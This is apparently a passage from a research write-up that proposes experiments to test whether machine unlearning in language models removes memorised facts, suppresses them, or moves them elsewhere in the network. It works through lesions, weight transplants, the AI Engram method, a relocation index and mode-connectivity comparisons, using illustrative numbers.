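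1. Teach a model several hundred facts that are independent of one another and impossible to guess.
2. Find the site that holds them, by lesioning it and by transplanting it into a model that never learned the facts. Use random sites of equal size as controls.
3. Unlearn the facts.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on most of the facts and test it on the rest.
5. Lesion the original site in this recovered model and test it again.
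6. Lesion the same site in a copy of the original model, give it the same retraining and test it, to find out whether a second copy existed before unlearning.
7. If the facts survived step 5, search for their new site and transplant it into the never-taught model.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 on copies of the model saved at several points during unlearning.

### Choosing the facts

Random birth years and driver's licence numbers suit this test better than email addresses, which often contain the person's name. The facts must also be independent of one another. Otherwise, retraining on some of them could teach the model the held-out ones again in any part of the network, and the result would look like relocation. Giving the same retraining to a model that was never taught the facts checks for this. Each fact should appear in several wordings, so that unlearning can't just suppress a shared opening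 phrase, as it did in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

To check whether a lesion has damaged more than its target, the experimenter also needs facts of the same kind as the target that the model is supposed to keep. But in preliminary experiments, Boglioni and colleagues found that some methods unlearned poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same kind of personal data, so they always paired different kinds, such as email addresses with phone numbers. The experimenter could avoid this problem by leaving some people's email addresses out of both sets and using them only for testing. Unlearning will probably suppress these addresses too, but they should return with retraining.

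Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning on facts from pretraining, because facts learned in fine-tuning may make a method look more robust than it is. Invented facts can't come from ordinary pretraining, but Boglioni and colleagues' LACUNA models are a reasonable compromise. The models learned about invented people during continued pretraining on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens of text and questions about those people. That is far more coverage than a private person would get in real training data.

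### Lesioning a site chosen in advance

Because each group of people in LACUNA has its own weights, the lesion can be exact: the experimenter resets those weights to their values from before the model learned about the people. For each weight $\theta_i$,

$$\theta_i^{\text{lesioned}} = \theta_i + m_i\,(\theta_i^{\text{pre}} - \theta_i)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 inside the site and 0 outside it, and $\theta_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the earlier value. Suppose a weight in Lindqvist's group was 0.20 at first, 0.26 after the model learned about her and 0.23 after unlearning. The lesion sets it to 0.20 in both the original and the unlearned model. Resetting is gentler than setting the weights to zero, which would also destroy whatever they did before the model had heard of Lindqvist.

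The lesion resets an exact set of weights, but this also undoes what they learned from ordinary text, which could change every weight during the same training. Resetting an equal number of weights elsewhere shows how much this matters. Each of LACUNA's six groups has 5% of the eligible weights, which leaves 70% for random control sites.

The other groups' weights make an even better control. If Lindqvist is in group 2, resetting group 2's weights should stop the model from answering "Ghent" without affecting its answers about people in group 5. Resetting group 5's weights should disrupt those answers and leave "Ghent" intact. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. It can't be explained by general damage or by one group's facts being harder to remember.

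### Transplanting the site

A transplant can show that a site carries the facts, whereas a lesion shows only that the model depends on the site. The experimenter copies the site's weights from the model that was taught the facts into one that wasn't, then asks the second model about the held-out people. Both models must start from the same pretrained weights, because otherwise the weights of one would not correspond to those of the other.

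Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 1,000 invented facts about films and actors, then transplanted the fine-tuned weights only while the model processed certain tokens. Using them for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using them everywhere except at those tokens left accuracy near zero. The second result rules out other routes to the answer that would work alone.

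They also found that, to recall a new fact, the attention blocks had to learn the form of the task and MLP blocks in the final layers had to learn the fact itself. A transplant might therefore fail because the recipient was never trained on questions of that form, even though the site contains the answer. To avoid this, the never-taught model should first be trained to answer the same questions about other people.

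Transplanting 5% of the weights may fail even with a suitable recipient, because scattered weights that were trained on a fact together with the surrounding network might be useless without that network. Lesion tests would still be informative, but the experimenter could no longer use a transplant to confirm a new site.

### Estimating a site with AI Engram

Nobody knows where a model stores a fact it learned in ordinary pretraining, so the experimenter has to estimate the site. One way is Kwon and colleagues' AI Engram method, which looks for a component $W^{+}$ of a layer's weights $W$ that meets the four criteria for an engram described earlier (specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity).

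Let $X^{+}$ contain the layer's inputs for the target texts and $X^{-}$ its inputs for reference texts. The component should match $W$ on the first and produce zero on the second, so the problem is to minimise

$$\|(W - W^{+})X^{+}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^{+}X^{-} = 0$$

Real inputs overlap too much to meet the second condition exactly. The formula they use is a softer version:

$$W^{+} = W\,\Sigma^{+}(\Sigma^{+} + \Sigma^{-})^{\dagger}, \qquad \Sigma^{\pm} = X^{\pm}(X^{\pm})^{\top}$$

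$\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ are input covariances, which measure how strongly each pattern occurs in the layer's inputs and which patterns occur together. If one pattern is independent of all others and has a total strength of 9 in the target texts and 1 in the reference texts, the engram keeps 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the layer's response to it. If the strengths were 1 and 99, the engram would keep 1%.

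Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a Llama model with one billion weights that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. They subtracted the engram for a tenth of the authors from different sets of weight matrices. In the table, exact memorisation is 1 for the original model and 0 for a model that never learned about those authors. The overall score combines forgetting, general ability and privacy, and higher is better.

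| Matrices changed | Exact memorisation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.028 | 0.819 |
| Attention queries and keys, and MLP gates | 0.076 | 0.819 |
| Attention queries and keys only | 0.554 | 0.510 |
| All except queries, keys and gates | 0.505 | 0.238 |

They conclude that the memory resides in the queries, keys and gates, which seems too strong. Changing only the other matrices still halved exact memorisation, and the low overall score in that row comes mostly from a privacy score of 0.099. Queries and keys also determine which tokens attention draws on, and gates help determine which MLP units become active. Changing them could therefore suppress a fact by blocking access to it while it remains in the value vectors.

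The method also makes assumptions that matter for relocation. It is derived for the change in the weights during learning, but the final formula uses the whole trained weights, as if the model had started from zero. When Kwon and colleagues used the actual change during fine-tuning instead, the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446. They explain that this version would need to adjust the layers in sequence, because editing one layer changes the inputs to the next. They describe the engram as a functional part of the finished model, not a reconstruction of what learning changed.

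The formula can also produce an engram for a fact the model never learned. Text about Lindqvist produces distinctive inputs whether or not the weights connect her with Ghent, so $W^{+}$ will not be zero. An experimenter would have to compute the engram in a model that was never taught the fact as well, and take the difference. The covariances are sums, so doubling the target text makes the engram larger. Every checkpoint therefore needs the same texts in the same quantities.

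LACUNA could show whether the method finds the right place. Boglioni and colleagues assigned people to individually scattered weights in some models and to whole attention heads and MLP neurons in others, and both kinds of model memorised the data about equally well. The second kind would be a fairer test, because the method's formula works with patterns across a whole layer.

### A relocation index

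After unlearning and retraining, the experimenter lesions the original site again. If the facts still depend on it, accuracy should fall about as much as it did before unlearning. If they now depend on another part of the network, it should hardly fall. The *relocation index* puts this on a scale:

$$R = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{recovered}} - A_{\text{recovered, lesioned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{original, lesioned}}}$$

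where each $A$ is accuracy on the held-out facts. An index near 0 means that the facts depend on the original site as much as before, and an index near 1 means that they no longer do.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly before the lesion and 30% after it, so the site accounts for 60 percentage points of its accuracy. After unlearning and retraining on other facts, the model answers 84% correctly.

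| Accuracy when the recovered model's site is lesioned | Accuracy lost | Relocation index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 53 points | 1 − 53/60 = 0.12 | The facts still depend on the original site |
| 80% | 4 points | 1 − 4/60 = 0.93 | The facts now depend on something else |

The index is meaningful only if the retrained model has recovered the facts. If unlearning removed them, the model might score 31% without the lesion and 30% with it, which gives an index of 0.98. Partial recovery also inflates the index, but by less. A model that recovers to only 50% and falls to 30% after the lesion gets an index of 0.67, although nearly everything it recovered depended on the old site.

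One way to correct the index is to divide each model's drop in accuracy by how far its accuracy was above chance before the drop. With chance at 25%, the original model lost 60 of its 65 points above chance, or 92%, and the partly recovered model lost 20 of its 25, or 80%. The corrected index is 1 − 0.80/0.92, or about 0.13.

Small tests will also give unreliable values. Deeb and Roger tested 157 facts in each of two runs and calculated that chance could move an accuracy by up to about 5.5 percentage points either way. If each accuracy in the example came from a separate sample of that size, the index of 0.12 would have a margin of roughly 0.14 either way, and the index of 0.93 a margin of roughly 0.10. With those margins, we could tell the two results apart but could not tell 0.12 from 0. Testing the same facts in every condition should narrow the margins. The margins do not include variation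 between training runs, so the whole procedure needs to be repeated with several random seeds.

LACUNA's released forget set has only 100 people for each kind of data. Holding out a fifth of them would leave 20 answers to score, so each accuracy would have a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. The experimenter could rotate the held-out fifth until every person had been tested once, which would reduce the margin to about 10 points. Another option is to train a new model on data about more people.

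### Checking for an earlier copy

The facts may have had a second copy all along, so an index of 0.93 does not yet show that they moved. To check, the experimenter lesions the site in the original model, then repeats the same retraining on the same facts. If the model then answers the held-out questions, the information must have been outside the site before unlearning began.

The table shows what each outcome would look like, again with invented numbers.

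| Outcome | Unlearned, then retrained | The same model after the lesion | Original model lesioned, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 31% | 30% | 31% |
| Suppression at the original site | 84% | 31% | 31% |
| Relocation | 84% | 80% | 31% |
| Prior duplication | 84% | 80% | 80% |

The experimenter should test both the original model and the recovered model twice, once immediately after the lesion and again after retraining. A second copy of the knowledge might contribute nothing until retraining makes it accessible, much as mice with CA1 silenced needed half an hour before they could recall an old fear. If the recovered model's accuracy falls to 31% and then returns to 80% after another round of retraining, a second copy exists but the model was not using it.

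The control gives stronger evidence when retraining restores accuracy than when it doesn't. Retraining may only need to undo a general tendency to withhold answers in the unlearned model, but it has to teach the lesioned original the retraining facts from the beginning, which might do less to expose a dormant copy. A lesioned model that stays at 31% could therefore still have had a dormant copy, and examining the new site directly can help determine whether it did.

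The average can also hide differences between facts. An index of 0.5 might mean that half of the facts moved completely or that every fact now depends partly on each site. The experimenter should record which facts survive the lesion and check whether the same ones survive after retraining with another seed.

### Searching for the new site

Suppose the recovered model still scores 80% without its original site, while the original model scores 30% without it. The two damaged models have identical weights inside the site, so the difference must come from weights outside it. The experimenter can take the model that scores 80%, reset half of the layers outside the site to their values before unlearning, and see whether accuracy falls. Repeating this with smaller and smaller groups of layers narrows down which weights cause the difference.

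This search could still find weights that control access to the facts without containing them. If a dormant copy of the facts existed from the start, resetting the weights that retraining changed to make it accessible would also lower accuracy.

Transplanting weights into a model that was never taught the facts can help show whether those weights contain the facts or only control access to them. The recipient might name Lindqvist's birthplace if the weights contain that fact, but should not be able to if they only control access. The experimenter should also transplant the same weights as they were before unlearning, and give both recipients the same retraining. If both then answer correctly, the site already held the facts before unlearning. If only the recipient of the later weights does, that is good evidence that the facts moved there.

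If an experimenter searches through many groups of layers, one is likely to look important by chance. In their work on self-repair, Ahmad and colleagues reduced this risk by using only the weights to choose which units to study, before they ran any interventions. The experimenter could use half of the held-out facts to find the site and the other half to confirm it, and would again need random sites of equal size for comparison.

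### Testing at several checkpoints

Kim and Fanselow could see a change over time because they operated on separate groups of rats at four delays after training. The equivalent for a model is to save a copy after, say, 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps of unlearning.

If the knowledge moved, transplants from the new site should fail at step 0 and start to work later. If the new site already held a copy, they should work from the beginning, provided the retraining can expose that copy. The index might rise in both cases, because unlearning could gradually damage the original site while leaving the other copy intact.

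Evenly spaced checkpoints may miss the period when accuracy falls. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, mixed the weights of an original model and its unlearned version in different proportions. The mixtures often behaved much like the original until the unlearned version made up a large share of the mixture. Word-for-word recall also tended to fall before knowledge of the content did. Mixing weights doesn't reproduce the path that training took, but the result suggests saving more checkpoints around the point where accuracy starts to fall.

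An experimenter can copy a saved model, then test, retrain and lesion each copy without affecting the others, which is impossible with an animal.

### Errors that could imitate a move

A lesion that is too large can hide relocation. If it destroys the model's ability to answer questions, accuracy falls from 84% to 25% wherever the facts are stored, and the index is 0.02. Testing the retained facts would expose this problem, because accuracy on them would collapse too.

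Resetting the site can cause a subtler version of this error. Retraining may have changed the site's weights in ways that help the model answer this form of question, and the reset would undo those changes too. Retraining only the last two transformer blocks, as Boglioni and colleagues did, avoids the problem because those blocks lie outside every group's site, but it may recover fewer facts.

When the experimenter disables units instead of resetting weights, the strength of the lesion is easy to misjudge. Ahmad and colleagues compare an ablation to a dose. Take a neuron that averages 0.8 on true statements and 0.2 on false ones. Setting it to 0.5 removes the information about truth, and setting it to 0.2 reverses it. They measure the dose as

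$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $v$ is the value the experimenter imposes, $m$ is the midpoint of 0.5, and $\Delta$ is the neuron's value for the false statement minus its value for the true one, here −0.6. The intact neuron has a dose of 1, and the midpoint has a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero gives −1.67, which signals "false" more strongly than a false statement would.

This could distort the relocation index, because unlearning may change a unit's normal activity. The same ablation would then be a larger or smaller intervention after unlearning than before. Resetting weights is less extreme, but the experimenter could still check the result by moving the weights a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way to their earlier values.

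Self-repair affects the denominator of the index. If other layers compensate for much of the lesion in the original model, accuracy might fall by only 20 points, from 90% to 70%. If unlearning weakens that compensation and the lesion now lowers accuracy by 30 points, the index would be −0.5, which has no sensible interpretation. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is noisy as well as incomplete, so a constant correction won't work. The index is only worth calculating when the first lesion has a large effect and the control lesions do not.

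Retraining may also miss facts that unlearning has hidden separately, and the experimenter would then mistake suppression or relocation for removal. A wider search over training settings can help. Deeb and Roger tested a model trained with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful knowledge hard to restore by fine-tuning. With a more extensive search than they used elsewhere, fine-tuning restored the model's accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model. Choosing the settings on one set of facts and reporting accuracy on another avoids inflating the score.

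### Models built to have a known answer

Nobody would know whether a negative result meant that relocation was absent or that the test couldn't detect it. The way to find out is to build models in which the answer is known, as Deeb and Roger did for suppression when they froze the layers that held the birthdays. LACUNA's method of confining facts to chosen weights makes it possible to build all four outcomes:

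| Outcome to build | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Removal | Reset the site, then train the model to withhold the answers |
| Suppression | Freeze the site, then train the rest of the model to withhold the answers |
| Relocation | Reset the site, teach the facts again in a second group of weights, freeze that group, then train the rest to withhold the answers |
| Prior duplication | Teach the facts in both groups from the start, save this as the original model, then reset the first group, freeze the second and train the rest to withhold the answers |

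The built relocation is artificial because the experimenter teaches the facts a second time, but its only purpose is to test whether the index, the duplication control and the search give correct results. If they can't detect a relocation the experimenter made deliberately, they are unlikely to detect an accidental one caused by unlearning.

Unlearning with OracleGrad is another useful comparison because it can't write the facts outside the original site. If the facts come back after retraining and the index is high, either a second copy already existed or something is wrong with the test.

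### Comparison with a model trained without the data

The weights of the never-taught model can also be compared with those of the unlearned model. If unlearning had the same effect as leaving the facts out of training, the two models should work in similar ways as well as give similar answers.

Cheng and Amiri tested this with *mode connectivity*, which asks whether two models can be joined by a path of intermediate models that all perform well. The simplest path is a straight line:

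$$\theta(t) = (1 - t)\,\theta_{\text{retrained}} + t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

At $t = 0.5$, every weight is halfway between its values in the two models. A *barrier* is a stretch of the straight path between the models where performance is worse than at either end. On the forget set, worse performance means that the model remembers more. If the two models answer 4% and 6% of the forgotten questions and the worst mixture answers 20%, the barrier is 14 points. Earlier work had linked a smooth straight path to models that rely on similar internal mechanisms.

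Cheng and Amiri tested unlearning methods by following a path from each unlearned model to a model retrained without the forget set. For most methods, measures of forgetting did not change smoothly along the path, even when the models at both ends were about equally useful for other tasks. Only NPO resembled retraining. Most unlearning methods therefore seem to produce similar behaviour to retraining through a different change to the model, which is evidence against treating them as equivalent to it. But the result doesn't show whether the knowledge was suppressed or relocated, because either could produce a barrier along the path.

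A barrier can be more informative if the facts are impossible to guess. Suppose neither the unlearned model nor the retrained model can name the held-out birthplaces, but a model made by mixing their weights can. The retrained model never had that information, so it must have come from the unlearned one. A smooth path would not show that the unlearned model had lost the information, because mixing the weights might fail to expose it.

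A path between two models can also be smooth on one measure but not on another. Cheng and Amiri joined two models that had unlearned the same news articles with RMU, using different random seeds. Measures of what the models remembered hardly changed along the path, but a measure of whether an attacker could tell that the articles had been in the training data swung between −100 and +100, the ends of its range.

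Retrained models can differ because of randomness in training alone, so the experimenter needs more than one. Kwon and colleagues compared image classifiers retrained with different seeds to see how much agreement to expect. On a scale where 1 means identical accuracy, these models scored 0.999 with ten classes and 0.985 with 100. Comparing retrained language models in the same way would show whether a barrier between an unlearned model and a retrained one is larger than the barriers between retrained models.
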